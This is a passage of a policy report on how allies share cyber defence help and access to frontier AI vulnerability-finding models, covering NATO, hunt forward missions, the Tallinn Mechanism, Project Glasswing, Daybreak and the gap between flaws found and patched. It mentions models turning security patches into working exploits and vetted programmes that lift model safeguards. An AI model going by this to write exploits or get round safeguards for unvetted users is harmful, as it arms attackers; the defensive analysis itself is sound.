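Finally, a stolen vaccine does not help anyone spread the disease. The Soviet Union and the United States could work together against smallpox during the Cold War because neither had to worry about where the doses ended up. Among AI defences, only finished products such as patches and vaccines are nearly as safe to share.

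## How allies help one another in cyber defence, and what recipients can absorb

Long before AI models could find flaws, governments were helping one another defend their networks by sending specialists, paying for equipment and passing on warnings. They would probably share AI defences through the same channels. This help has arrived faster than recipients could use it, a problem that also slowed COVAX in 2021 and 2022, when health ministries could not use vaccine doses as fast as they arrived.

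### NATO's pledge and its emergency help

In the 2016 Cyber Defence Pledge, NATO leaders reaffirmed that each member is responsible for defending its own networks under Article 3 of the North Atlantic Treaty, which requires members to be able to defend themselves. Crowther (2026), in *How NATO is facing mounting cybersecurity challenges*, explains that to prevent "free riding in cyberspace", the alliance helps members build their own capability but does not protect their networks for them.

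In 2023 the leaders added national goals to the pledge. A NATO official, Christian-Marc Lifländer, called them "almost minimum requirements", according to The Record's *NATO allies' new cyber pledges to remain classified*. A minimum for every member suits the weakest-link rule, but NATO keeps the goals secret, so voters and outside experts cannot tell which members fall short. When Baranski and colleagues hid individual contributions from players in an experiment, effort collapsed. Allied governments at least know what they agreed to, but there is no published ranking to embarrass laggards, as there is for defence spending.

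One of NATO's two ways of helping a member under attack is the Virtual Cyber Incident Support Capability, which its leaders launched in 2023. *Cyber Solidarity in the Making* (Alatalu 2025) describes it as a clearing house. The member under attack sends a request to NATO headquarters, which passes it to allies that have offered skills such as analysing malicious software. Allies that agree to help do so remotely, which avoids diplomatic clearances and travel. Twenty countries tested the arrangement in April 2025 in an exercise hosted by the Czech Republic. Participants told Alatalu that governments were still wary of letting foreign experts into critical systems, many of which belong to private companies.

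The other is NATO's Rapid Reaction Teams, which can assist a member if the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's main decision-making body, approves. NATO has very few cyber forces of its own, so most of the expertise belongs to the larger allies and a few well-prepared small ones. The Integrated Cyber Defence Centre, due by 2028, will grow out of the centre in Belgium that protects NATO's own networks. The new centre is unlikely to take over protecting a member's poorly defended ministries.

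NATO is stricter where its members' military networks connect. Under Federated Mission Networking, which grew out of the network that allied forces used in Afghanistan, a national network must meet NATO's technical and security standards before it can connect. This gives an ally that wants to take part in joint operations a reason to improve, and the others need not connect to its network until it does. The scheme does not cover civilian networks, such as those of tax offices and hospitals.

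### American teams on allied networks

In a "hunt forward" mission, a foreign government invites specialists from US Cyber Command to search its networks for intruders. After the Iranian cyberattack on Albania in 2022, for example, the United States sent about two dozen military personnel. The host learns who is in its network and how they got in, but its own staff still have to keep them out after the Americans leave.

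The Americans gain from these missions too. They see attackers' tools before they appear in the United States, and they often publish samples so that security companies everywhere can recognise them. SecurityWeek reported that the missions had led to the release of more than 90 samples. In the joint-product model, a mission produces a private benefit for the host, another for the United States and a public one for everybody else. The benefit to the United States may explain why the programme has lasted even though the host gets its help free.

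Cyber Command carried out about five hunt forward missions in 2018 and about 25 in 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CYBERCOM Working 25 Hunt Forward Missions This Year* (2024). The hosts have included Lithuania, Latvia, Canada and Zambia. The annual number then levelled off. *Posture Statement of Lieutenant General William J. Hartman* (2025), given to Congress, reports "more than two dozen" missions for 2024, and *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026) reports the same figure for 2025. Since the programme began, Cyber Command has carried out more than 100 missions in over 30 countries.

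At that rate a typical host gets less than one visit a year, and a visit finds only the intruders who are there at the time. Hunt forward is also a tiny part of Cyber Command's work, which included more than 8,000 missions in 2025 (Nextgov, *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says*, 2026). Its commander, Rudd, told Congress that its forces were "insufficiently scaled for the threat environment". An AI model that did part of the searching could let the same number of specialists visit more networks.

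Allies can also stop helping, or not fully support a recipient's requests. According to Alatalu, the US defence secretary abruptly halted Cyber Command's assistance to Ukraine in early 2025, during the war. In 2023, Albania's prime minister complained that Congress was not fully supporting his requests for money, although the United States had helped his country the year before.

Host countries' concerns about sovereignty also limit these missions, because a host that lets in a hunt team shows a foreign military how its networks work and where they are weakest. Japan hesitated for this reason in 2020, even though Chinese hackers were inside its defence networks. AI does not remove the problem, because a model cannot search a network without access to it.

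### The Tallinn Mechanism for Ukraine

Ukraine had been receiving foreign cyber aid for years when Estonia persuaded a group of donors to coordinate it in 2023. The resulting Tallinn Mechanism covers civilian cyber defence and began work that December. EU Cyber Direct's *From National Initiatives to Regional Impact* describes how it works. A Ukrainian institution proposes a project, and two Ukrainian working groups review it, one for technical soundness and the other for fit with national priorities. Approved projects go into a digital catalogue, from which donor governments choose what to pay for. The donors' own development agencies and contractors then buy the equipment or services, so the Ukrainian authorities never handle the money.

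This gives each side a veto, because Ukraine decides what it needs and the donors keep control of their funds, but it also creates many points where a project can stall. By early 2025 Ukraine had approved many projects and donors were ready to pay for them, but little was being delivered. In May 2025 Ukraine set up a project office to move them along. In its first year the office completed seven projects worth nearly €6 million, for recipients including the Chornobyl nuclear plant and the border guard. More than 20 others were under way and about 70 were waiting for donors to review them. At seven a year, those 90 or so would take about 13 years, though the office's first year was probably its slowest.

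In October 2025, members of the Tallinn Mechanism pledged a further €60.9 million for that year, bringing the total to €241.7 million, according to the Government of Sweden's *Tallinn Mechanism Partners Commit Over 241.7 million euros* (2025). The Italian Foreign Ministry's *Statement from 9th Tallinn Mechanism Meeting* (2026) gives a total of €302.6 million by March 2026. The difference is exactly €60.9 million, so the later figure may count the 2025 money twice.

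Funding for the Tallinn Mechanism seems to have slowed in 2026. By early November its members, now fifteen with the addition of Spain, had allotted just over €32.4 million for the year, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Україна запропонувала новий механізм оперативної кібердопомоги на зустрічі Талліннського механізму в Римі*. The mechanism was the best-organised scheme of its kind, but after three years it still had no quick way to spend money in an emergency. At the Rome meeting, Ukraine proposed a special fund for urgent needs because it expected more Russian attacks on its infrastructure over the winter, and the partners welcomed the idea.

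A parallel effort by companies and volunteers, the Cyber Defense Assistance Collaborative, mostly bypassed the committees and gave help in kind. Alatalu reports that it had supplied 24 Ukrainian organisations with 2,600 defensive tools and 1,600 training sessions, worth over $40 million. That is an average of about 108 tools and 67 training sessions per organisation, although many of the tools were probably licences for the same few products. The training may have mattered as much as the tools, since the organisations needed people who could run them.

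### The EU's reserve of private responders

The European Union instead hires private companies to respond to cyberattacks. Its *Cyber Solidarity Act* of 2025 set up a network of regional hubs for detecting attacks and an emergency mechanism, which includes a Cybersecurity Reserve of companies that member states can call on after a serious incident. Under ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve*, a national authority sends its request to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which assesses it. ENISA has already contracted the responders, so the state does not have to look for a company during a crisis, and it pays nothing at that point.

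The EU Cybersecurity Reserve has a small budget. The European Commission's *ENISA to operate the EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (2025) puts it at €36 million, which has to last until 2027. Shared equally, that would be about €1.3 million for each of the 27 member states. Other emergency schemes could copy the reserve's rule that states can use leftover expert days for prevention (ENISA, 2025).

Small states complain that the reserve's certification rules may favour large security companies from richer countries, and that the EU's tendering procedures may be too demanding for the small firms in smaller member states. Officials in several capitals told Alatalu that they could name local companies they would like to see take part, but that none had shown interest. If the money goes mostly to large foreign firms, a small state will recover its systems after an attack but gain few specialists of its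 own.

The reserve can also help countries outside the EU, but only if their agreements with the EU's Digital Europe funding programme allow it. Moldova was the only such country that had benefited by the time the Commission asked member governments to open the reserve to Ukraine, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission calls on EU Council to authorise support for Ukraine*. ENISA would not disclose which services it had supplied or to whom. A government may well not want attackers to know that it needed help, but the secrecy also keeps other donors from learning what worked. Nobody has published evidence on whether the reserve shortens recovery.

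### From a finding to an installed patch

Most of these arrangements deliver expertise, equipment or warnings. A frontier model would add far more findings. Whether a finding protects anyone depends on the recipient's absorptive capacity, its ability to turn a tool or a finding into working protection. For a software flaw, this takes six steps:

1. Find the flaw.
2. Confirm that it is real and that an attacker could use it.
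3. Rank it against the other known flaws.
4. Write a patch.
5. Test that the patch works and breaks nothing else.
6. Install it on every affected machine.

If k1 to k6 are the numbers of flaws that the recipient can handle at each step in a month, then the number it can fix in a month is

min(k1, k2, k3, k4, k5, k6)

The weakest-link rule also applies within a single organisation. Finding flaws faster speeds up the whole process only if finding them was the slowest step, and for most organisations it is not. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt make the same point in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a policy memo for the US government. They argue that faster discovery can even help attackers if the organisations running the software cannot keep up with the fixes.

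Suppose a ministry's team can install 20 patches a month and used to learn of about 20 flaws a month. A donor then gives the team a model that raises the number of findings to 100 a month. The team can still install only 20 patches, so the backlog grows by 80 findings a month. After a year, 960 findings are waiting, and if the team works through them in order, the newest will wait four years.

The flaws existed before the model found them, so the ministry's software is no more or less secure than it was. But the ministry now holds a list of 960 ways into its own systems.

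The ministry can do better by choosing which findings to fix first, but the same people usually check findings and install patches, so checking leaves less time for patching. Suppose a team has 160 working hours a month, needs one hour to confirm and rank a finding and eight to test and install a patch, and one finding in ten is dangerous. If it fixes findings in the order they arrive, it installs 20 patches, two of which close a dangerous flaw. If it instead checks about 89 findings and fixes only the dangerous ones, it installs about nine patches, all of which close a dangerous flaw.

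The table extends the example to a model that checks and ranks findings itself, without using staff time or making mistakes.

| Findings a month | Who checks and ranks them | Hours to test and install a patch | Dangerous flaws fixed a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Nobody | 8 | 2 of 10 |
| 100 | Staff | 8 | 9 of 10 |
| 100 | AI | 8 | 10 of 10 |
| 400 | Staff | 8 | 9 of 40 |
| 400 | AI | 8 | 20 of 40 |
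| 400 | AI | 4 | 40 of 40 |

With 100 findings, most of the gain comes simply from ranking them, and AI adds little to what the staff can do. If a donor supplies only a better way to find flaws, the ministry moves from the second row to the fourth. It then has 400 findings, but its staff still have to check them, so it fixes the same nine flaws as before. Having AI check the 400 findings doubles the number of dangerous flaws fixed, after which installing the fixes becomes the limit.

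Real models make mistakes, and if one wrongly dismisses a dangerous flaw, staff who rely on it will not look at that flaw again. The example also assumes that a patch exists. For widely used software, the maker does the first four steps, and the queue forms with the maker, as it did with Mythos Preview's findings. For software that only one country uses, such as Ukraine's tax program, the recipient may have to find and pay someone to write the patch. An ally with a lot of local software therefore gains more from a model that can also write fixes.

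### Organisations that have always patched slowly

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) examines companies that most studies of AI and cyber security leave out. It calls them "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, employ few security staff and install updates late. It contrasts them with companies such as Google, which search their own code for flaws and can adopt new defences quickly.

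Their best figures come from a British government survey. Only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 per cent had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and 19 per cent had trained any staff in cyber security in the past year. Two weeks is about 17 times the average time attackers took to exploit a newly disclosed flaw, according to the IAPS figure, and companies with an update policy may not follow it. Utilities and town halls in a poorer ally are unlikely to do better than these businesses in a rich country.

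Murphy and Stone think that such neglect used to make some economic sense. A criminal attacks when the expected gain exceeds the cost, or

p × V > c

where p is the chance of success, V is what a successful attack would earn and c is what the attempt costs. Skilled attackers are scarce and expensive, so they ignore most of the poorly defended organisations they could break into. The risk of arrest keeps the number of attacks down further.

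Suppose a town council would pay a ransom of £40,000 and an attack has a 5 per cent chance of success. The expected gain is £2,000, so a human team whose work costs £10,000 has no financial reason to attack. An AI agent can make an attempt for £65, by the British government's estimate, so the council loses the protection that attackers' high costs gave it. Even if better defences cut the chance of success to 0.2 per cent, the expected gain would be £80 and the attack would still be profitable.

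AI also lets attackers write exploits sooner after a flaw becomes known. Murphy and Stone conclude that organisations that are behind will need to patch faster than the best-defended companies do today.

The paper makes an argument about incentives and does not measure a surge in attacks. Its argument also fits criminals better than states. Iran did not attack Albania for money, and most of the incidents that Vergara Cobos counted in developing countries had political motives. Among recipients in those countries, AI may raise the risk most for hospitals, water companies and local governments, because being unprofitable to attack protected them, while it never gave ministries much protection.

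Murphy and Stone note that companies usually increase their security spending sharply after a successful attack. Governments seem to behave similarly, as Japan did after the discovery of Chinese hackers in its networks. A donor with an offer of help ready may therefore find an ally most willing to take on staff and change its habits just after an incident.

Slow organisations get some protection from fast ones. A ministry that uses Apple's phones or keeps its records on Google's servers benefits from those companies' security teams without hiring anyone. But most large organisations also run software they wrote or adapted themselves, which those companies do not look after.

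### What it costs to run the best models

Even if the donor charges nothing for the licence, the recipient still has to pay to run a frontier model. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, and they compare relying on it to shooting down cheap drones with missiles that cost millions of dollars.

For finding flaws, cost matters less than the comparison suggests. Anthropic's runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20 each and together produced several dozen findings. A team that installs 20 patches a month would need at least a month or two to deal with them. A small ministry would therefore run out of staff time long before it ran out of money for the model.

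Cost matters far more for continuous work, such as reading every security alert on a large network. At $20 per item, a model that handled 1,000 items a day would cost $7.3 million a year, and a model at one twenty-fifth of the price would cost $292,000. These figures are only illustrative, because reading an alert takes less computing than searching a program for flaws, but the ratio would hold. A smaller model is often good enough for sorting alerts, so an ally could use the expensive model occasionally on its most important code and a cheap one every day for everything else.

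### Whether staff matter more than frontier access

Attackers often don't need to find a new flaw. Those in Albania used one that was already public, and those who attacked Viasat used a badly configured log-in device. Nobody had installed the available update in the first case or corrected the setting in the second. The defenders would have learned little from a frontier model that a careful administrator could not already have known. For a recipient in that position, two more administrators and two-factor authentication for everyone would probably prevent more harm than the best AI model.

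Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt put more hope in AI that does defensive work itself. They argue that attackers face fewer barriers to using AI than most defenders do, and that automating this work could help close the gap. They want the US government to develop systems that test networks automatically and help with patching. For hospitals and power companies that cannot shut down to install an update, they propose AI that recommends other measures. Such a system might suggest cutting an old machine off from the rest of the network until the next maintenance period.

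This could work well for confirming, ranking and testing, where the example above shows large gains once findings pile up. The last step is harder. Murphy and Stone note that organisations with years of neglected systems and awkward procedures do not benefit straightforwardly from better AI. A model may write a perfect patch for a hospital's scheduling system, but a person with authority still has to decide when to take that system offline. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt themselves say that turning access into protection takes expertise and a willingness to experiment, which many defenders lack, so a recipient needs some skilled staff before AI can reduce its need to hire more.

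Some small allies already have cyber specialists, and Crowther lists Estonia and the Netherlands among smaller countries with strong cyber capabilities. Such states can already act on reports of software flaws and may lack only access to a frontier model. Allies without specialists would benefit less from that access. A donor would help them more by paying for a small national team that checks findings for every ministry, and by using its own model on the software they all run. Before choosing, the donor could ask how long the ally took to install its last 20 urgent patches. If it took months, or if nobody knows, the donor should hold off on giving the ally a better way to find flaws.

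## Programmes that give allied defenders frontier models

By December 2026 two American companies were giving some allied governments managed access to models that find flaws in software. Anthropic did this through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI through Trusted Access for Cyber and a larger programme called Daybreak. The companies choose who gets access, subject to American export rules.

### Project Glasswing

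Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 because it thought no company had safeguards strong enough for a public release of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic counts about 50 original partners, while Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) counts about 40. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that the company was adding about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries. They included power, water, healthcare and communications companies, and many were vendors whose software other organisations rely on.

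Anthropic looked for partners whose code would cause great damage if attackers got into it. For most of them, it estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This standard suits the maker of a popular operating system, but a small state's local systems cannot meet it. The 2022 ransomware attack on Costa Rica, which has about five million people, would have fallen far short. Partners must also meet Anthropic's security requirements before they get access, which is harder for a poorly staffed ministry.

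Partners mainly use the model to scan their own code. Many also use it to write patches and to check new code before release. In its May and June updates, Anthropic did not explain what it records about partners' work or what it charges them. A government would want to know what the company records before sending it sensitive code.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Axios reports that Fable 5 blocks some high-risk security requests and passes them to a weaker model, and that Anthropic set the blocks cautiously, so they also catch some legitimate work. Glasswing partners could upgrade to Mythos 5, a less restricted version. A US export directive interrupted access to both models later that month. Since the public release, partners' main advantage has been facing fewer safeguards. Security professionals outside Glasswing can apply to Anthropic's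 Cyber Verification Program, which lifts some safeguards on its other models for work such as testing a client's defences.

### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme admits far more users. OpenAI vets researchers and organisations and gives them versions of its models with fewer guardrails, so they can hunt for bugs, study malicious software and take apart attackers' tools. The programme also includes grants for work on vulnerabilities and the security of software suppliers, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI expands cyber defence programme with trusted access and industry partnerships*.

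Daybreak has two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers OpenAI's ordinary models for common defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers specialised cyber models to organisations approved for more sensitive tasks. Users may review software, investigate suspicious activity, confirm flaws and test fixes, but only on systems they have authority to work on. By September 2026, 2,000 approved organisations were using Daybreak, including security companies, defence organisations and police forces. That was about ten times as many as Glasswing had in June. Like Anthropic, OpenAI did not explain in its announcement what it logs.

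That announcement, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), also promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support for defenders with little money. The subsidy is several times what the Tallinn Mechanism's governments had pledged to Ukraine by March 2026, but most of it is OpenAI's own product, so it probably costs the company less than $1 billion. OpenAI also wants recipients to use the subsidy within about six months, after which a water utility that has built its security around Daybreak may be unable to afford it.

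The subsidy goes first to water systems, electricity operators, local governments and small banks in the United States, and OpenAI planned to extend the programme to partner countries within weeks. One pilot gives American state and local defenders access along with guided training in checking findings, ranking them and coordinating repairs. Defenders in a small allied country would need the same help.

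### Which governments have access

According to Axios, the governments of the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and South Korea had access to Mythos by 9 June, as did the European Union. Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations*, citing the Financial Times, adds NATO and ENISA to that list. Zorz (2026) reports in *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* that Daybreak's users include NATO's communications agency, ENISA, national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation.

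These accounts name ten national governments. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand) form the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance. Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, is by far the poorest of the ten. The accounts name no government in Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia. They omit Albania, Costa Rica and Moldova, which have all needed foreign help with cyberattacks. Anthropic did not name the countries where its newer partners are based, so some may be in poorer states. The access given to NATO and ENISA does not make up for these omissions. NATO's agency provides the models to the alliance's core institutions, and each member still has to protect its own ministries.

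Even rich governments have had trouble getting into these programmes. According to Cyber Daily, a European Commission spokesperson said in May 2026 that officials had met Anthropic four or five times without discussing access to Mythos, though OpenAI had already offered its own model. The EU had access to Mythos a few weeks later. Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic. A small state without an embassy official to spare for lobbying would do badly.

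The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) complains that "non-transparent, foreign-led processes" often determine who can use frontier models. The Commission planned to publish a blueprint by the end of 2026 with criteria for choosing European users, including public authorities, operators of critical infrastructure and security companies. The blueprint would guide developers but not oblige them to admit anyone. The Commission will also explore buying access jointly, which could help smaller members with little bargaining power alone. A planned testing platform will help them less, because participants must supply their own model access and pay their own costs.

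Axios, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic placed about six engineers inside the US National Security Agency (NSA) to help the agency use Mythos in offensive operations. An ally that gets a similar model for defence must therefore trust both Anthropic and the NSA.

### What defenders have found with the models

NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. If a million-line program comes to about ten million tokens, this would be enough to read it 30,000 times. The figure is a peak and does not measure how much the models improved NATO's defences. EconoTimes' *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not state the period it covers. The head of NATO's agency said that wider use would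 help it understand the economics of the models and compare competing products, so the agency was still working out how much it benefits from them.

ENISA and CERT-EU, the response team for the EU's own institutions, published better evidence in November 2026. They reviewed 27 software projects using several frontier models, including OpenAI's, and tools such as a security plug-in for OpenAI's coding agent. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 possible issues and confirmed about 84 (95 per cent). The low rate of false alarms matters to a ministry with little staff time for checking reports.

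The review did not measure how many flaws the models missed or show how one company's model performed alone. According to Fox and Lion's *NATO uses 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month for cyber defence* (2026), it tested source code and not running applications. It would therefore not have caught mistakes like the badly configured log-in device that let attackers into Viasat's network. Separately, ENISA used OpenAI's models to find four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions use, and all four now have fixes.

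A confirmed issue may also be harmless. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a free program for transferring data that has many billions of installations. In his October talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), he described recent AI reports as mostly well written and technically correct but often wrong about whether a bug threatens security. Similarly, Anthropic reports that when security firms checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, 91 per cent were real, but only 62 per cent were as serious as the model had estimated.

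Ukraine is the clearest case of a poorer state under attack receiving this kind of help. OpenAI announced on 23 September that it would give Ukrainian teams access to Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure. The access is free and includes the GPT-5.6 Sol model, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI надасть Україні систему Daybreak* (2026), which cites the BBC. Ukraine's response team handled nearly 6,000 incidents in 2025, including attacks on hospitals and energy companies. Jamie MacColl of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told the BBC that technology companies help Ukraine partly out of altruism and partly for the valuable data and intelligence they get in return. American hunt forward missions bring the United States a similar private benefit. A poor state that Russia is not attacking has less such data and intelligence to offer.

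By mid-November the Ukrainian ministry was using Daybreak, but Zorz does not report how many flaws were found or fixed there. Ukraine had already received AI tools from Google, so Daybreak's effect would be hard to isolate even with those figures.

### From flaws found to flaws fixed

Anthropic has published the most detailed record of what happens after a model finds a flaw. Its update *Project Glasswing* (22 May 2026) describes using Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. The table shows what happened to these more serious flaws.

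| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| The model rated them high or critical | 6,202 |
| Security firms or Anthropic checked them | 1,752 |
| The checkers confirmed that they were real | 1,587 |
| The checkers confirmed that they were high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic reported them to maintainers as high or critical | 530 |
| Maintainers patched them | 75 |

Maintainers had fixed about 14 per cent of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and 1.2 per cent of those the model had rated as serious. The 530 include some that Anthropic reported without checking them first, at maintainers' request. A patch took two weeks on average. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were overloaded, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly.

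Maintainers eventually fixed more flaws than the count shows. Many had received their reports only recently, and the usual deadline for publishing a flaw is 90 days. Anthropic may also have missed patches released without a public notice. But it accepts that its reports were adding to the workload of already overworked maintainers.

Organisations that fix their own code have done much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Corporate customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker public model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says they were fast largely because they did not have to go through volunteer maintainers. This suggests that an ally could get useful results from a public model on software it owns, if it has programmers who know the code. It has to wait for the maker to fix software it does not own.

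### How repairs reach states without access

A state without a frontier model can still benefit from one by installing the patches that others produce. Finding a flaw in shared software follows the best-shot rule, while installing the patch on connected networks is closer to the weakest-link rule.

Suppose that several states use the same program. Let D be the chance that the best-equipped defender finds a particular flaw and gets it fixed before an attacker finds it, and assume that the other defenders find only what this one would have found anyway. If q is the share of a state's machines that get the patch in time, the chance that a given machine there is protected is

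D × q

A small state with q = 0.4 has a figure of 0.08 when D is 0.2. If a company with a frontier model raises D to 0.8, the state's figure rises to 0.32, even if the state has no access to the model. Giving the state access adds nothing, because D stays at 0.8. Helping it install patches on 90 per cent of its machines raises the figure to 0.72.

Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI and NASK Sign AI Safety Partnership* that CERT Polska, Poland's national response team, gained access to OpenAI's cyber models in July 2026 and used them in September to find six critical flaws in RouterOS, the software on routers made by the Latvian company MikroTik. CERT Polska's researchers directed the work and checked the findings on real systems. MikroTik released fixes, which make routers safer wherever their owners install them. Mills reports that the fixes came before anyone exploited the flaws, but according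 to Zorz, CERT Polska confirmed that the fixes stop the attacks it had seen, so some attacks may have come first.

Repairs can leave a slow state worse off, because each patch shows attackers where the flaw was. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview turned eight of 18 Firefox security patches into working exploits. Let a be the chance that attackers find and use a flaw that nobody has fixed, and b the higher chance that they use it against an unpatched machine once a patch is public. A repair reduces the expected number of machines lost only if (1 − q) × b is less than a, or

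q > 1 − a/b

If a is 0.1 and b is 0.5, a state must patch more than 80 per cent of its machines in time to benefit from upstream repair, meaning repair by the software's maker. As attackers get better models, they will find more flaws without waiting for patches. If a rises to 0.3, the threshold falls to 40 per cent. Upstream repair therefore becomes a safer policy for poorly staffed states as attackers improve, though these states face more danger overall.

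Many organisations patch far too slowly. *EU cyber scores look healthy* (Zorz, 2026) reports an ENISA finding that 45 per cent of surveyed IT service providers took more than three months to patch critical systems, while IAPS puts the average time to exploitation at 20 hours. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that monthly disclosures of flaws doubled in 2026, and that half of the flaws found by AI allow an attacker to run code on a machine remotely.

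Stenberg's experience is a reason not to send many allies to search the same software. Several people now run the same tools on curl and report the same flaws. The maintainers need hours or days to assess each report. Few reports include a fix, although fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick. An extra ally searching curl could slow its repair. That ally would help more by searching its own tax software, which nobody else is examining, or by paying someone to help curl's maintainers with existing reports.

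### The dispute over tiered access

In 2025, researchers at IAPS made the case for "differential access", their term for shaping access to AI so that it helps defenders more than attackers. Under their scheme, developers promote the widest possible use of low-risk capabilities, manage access to riskier ones through vetting and monitoring, and give the most dangerous only to a select few. Developers also weigh how important each defender is and how safely it can use the model. The researchers also proposed a small trusted group of organisations that maintain software others depend on, much like Glasswing's first partners.

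Managed access gives these organisations time to fix flaws before attackers get equally capable models. It also tends to exclude the states that most need help, because a ministry with few specialists will usually fail a test of how safely it can use the tool. The IAPS researchers proposed another route for such defenders, in which a government or developer keeps the strongest model and uses it to test their networks for them. This suits a poor ally better than direct access to the model, but direct access is mostly what Glasswing and Daybreak have offered so far.

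The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, objects to tiering altogether. It argues that when a company or a regulator chooses who gets the best tools, large firms win, smaller defenders remain exposed, and companies spend money on lobbyists and compliance that they could have spent on better products. R Street also thinks defenders gain more than attackers from equal access, since a bank can scan its own source code and attackers usually cannot scan the bank's.

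Glasswing's membership supports the charge that it favours large firms. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), who helped develop the idea of differential access, concede in *Beyond Glasswing* that the first group was heavily weighted towards big American companies. But a market for access would also favour buyers with money. A Moldovan hospital that Anthropic overlooks would probably not outbid an American bank, and it would still need people to install the fixes.

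R Street also argues that restrictions achieve little because attackers already have good open-weight models. It cites tests by Aisle, a security company, in which all eight cheap models, one costing 11 cents per million tokens, detected the flaw behind Mythos Preview's best-known exploit of FreeBSD, a free operating system. However, Aisle had given the models the relevant code, which made the task much easier than searching a whole operating system. Detecting a flaw is also easier than exploiting it. By R Street's figures, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.6 per cent and Mythos Preview 83.1 per cent on a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, but Anthropic's Firefox tests showed a far wider gap in writing exploits. Restrictions may therefore still deny attackers something valuable, even if cheap models can find many flaws.

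Aisle's result is more encouraging for states that no programme has admitted. If a cheap model can recognise a flaw when shown the right piece of code, a small team that knows its own software could find many flaws without permission from an American company. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* also advises defenders to bring AI into their routine work, because the speed of adoption matters most.

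Ee and Kraprayoon accept the need for managed access but argue that developers and governments have put too little effort into helping defenders use the models they receive. They compare restrictions on frontier models to pandemic lockdowns, which give time for vaccination. China kept COVID-19 out for two years but did not vaccinate enough of its elderly people, and many died when it reopened. Ee and Kraprayoon fear a similar outcome if defenders waste the time that restrictions give them, since open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only about eight months.

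Ee and Kraprayoon want a government programme modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop COVID-19 vaccines quickly. It would first choose which defenders to help, starting with energy, water, transport and communications, and with the software that many sectors share. Next, it would turn models into tools for particular settings. They point to an American research programme that is spending more than $40 million on finding and patching flaws in hospital systems, with a full-scale digital copy of a hospital for testing. Finally, engineers would work inside organisations that cannot install the tools themselves.

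They think allies would need the same help, and that credits for using a model would not be enough. This fits the evidence from Glasswing, where repair was much slower than discovery, and from earlier cyber aid, which recipients often could not absorb. The engineers would be hard to find, because the United States has many understaffed water utilities of its own. Donors could reach more allies by helping a security company or cloud provider that already serves many of them, as Ee and Kraprayoon also recommend.

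In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, perhaps without safeguards. If that forecast is right, an ally that gets access in the second half of 2027 will be catching up with attackers who already have similar tools.

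## Whether the shared tools favour attack or defence

If attackers will soon have models as good as Mythos Preview, a donor needs to know whether such models help attack more than defence, and whether its adversaries already have one. International relations scholars have studied the balance between attack and defence since the Cold War, and some of their work now covers software flaws.

### What the offence-defence balance is

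The American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the idea of an offence-defence balance its standard form in 1978. Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy another state's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. Two tests are how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, and whether a state with given forces does better by striking first. When defence has the advantage, states that only want to keep what they have can arm themselves without alarming their neighbours much.

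*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that the balance between attack and defence can change as both sides spend more. Under a common definition, the balance is 3 to 1 if an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million. This assumes that $6 million would be just enough against $2 million, but the attacker might need more or less.

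Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, argues that an offence-defence balance exists only for a specific operation, with specific goals, between adversaries with specific skills. Slayton assesses the balance by subtracting the cost of attack and of defence from the benefit of each, then comparing the results. Both costs depend heavily on how well an organisation manages complicated technology. Many officials believe that offence dominates in cyberspace because attackers break into networks so often, but Slayton blames most failures of cyber defence on poor management.

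Slayton's main case is Stuxnet, malware that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges. It probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and it delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months. Learning how Iranian engineers ran the centrifuges was the expensive part, because little of that knowledge was stored on computers. But the nuclear programme mattered so much to both sides that the costs did not deter them.

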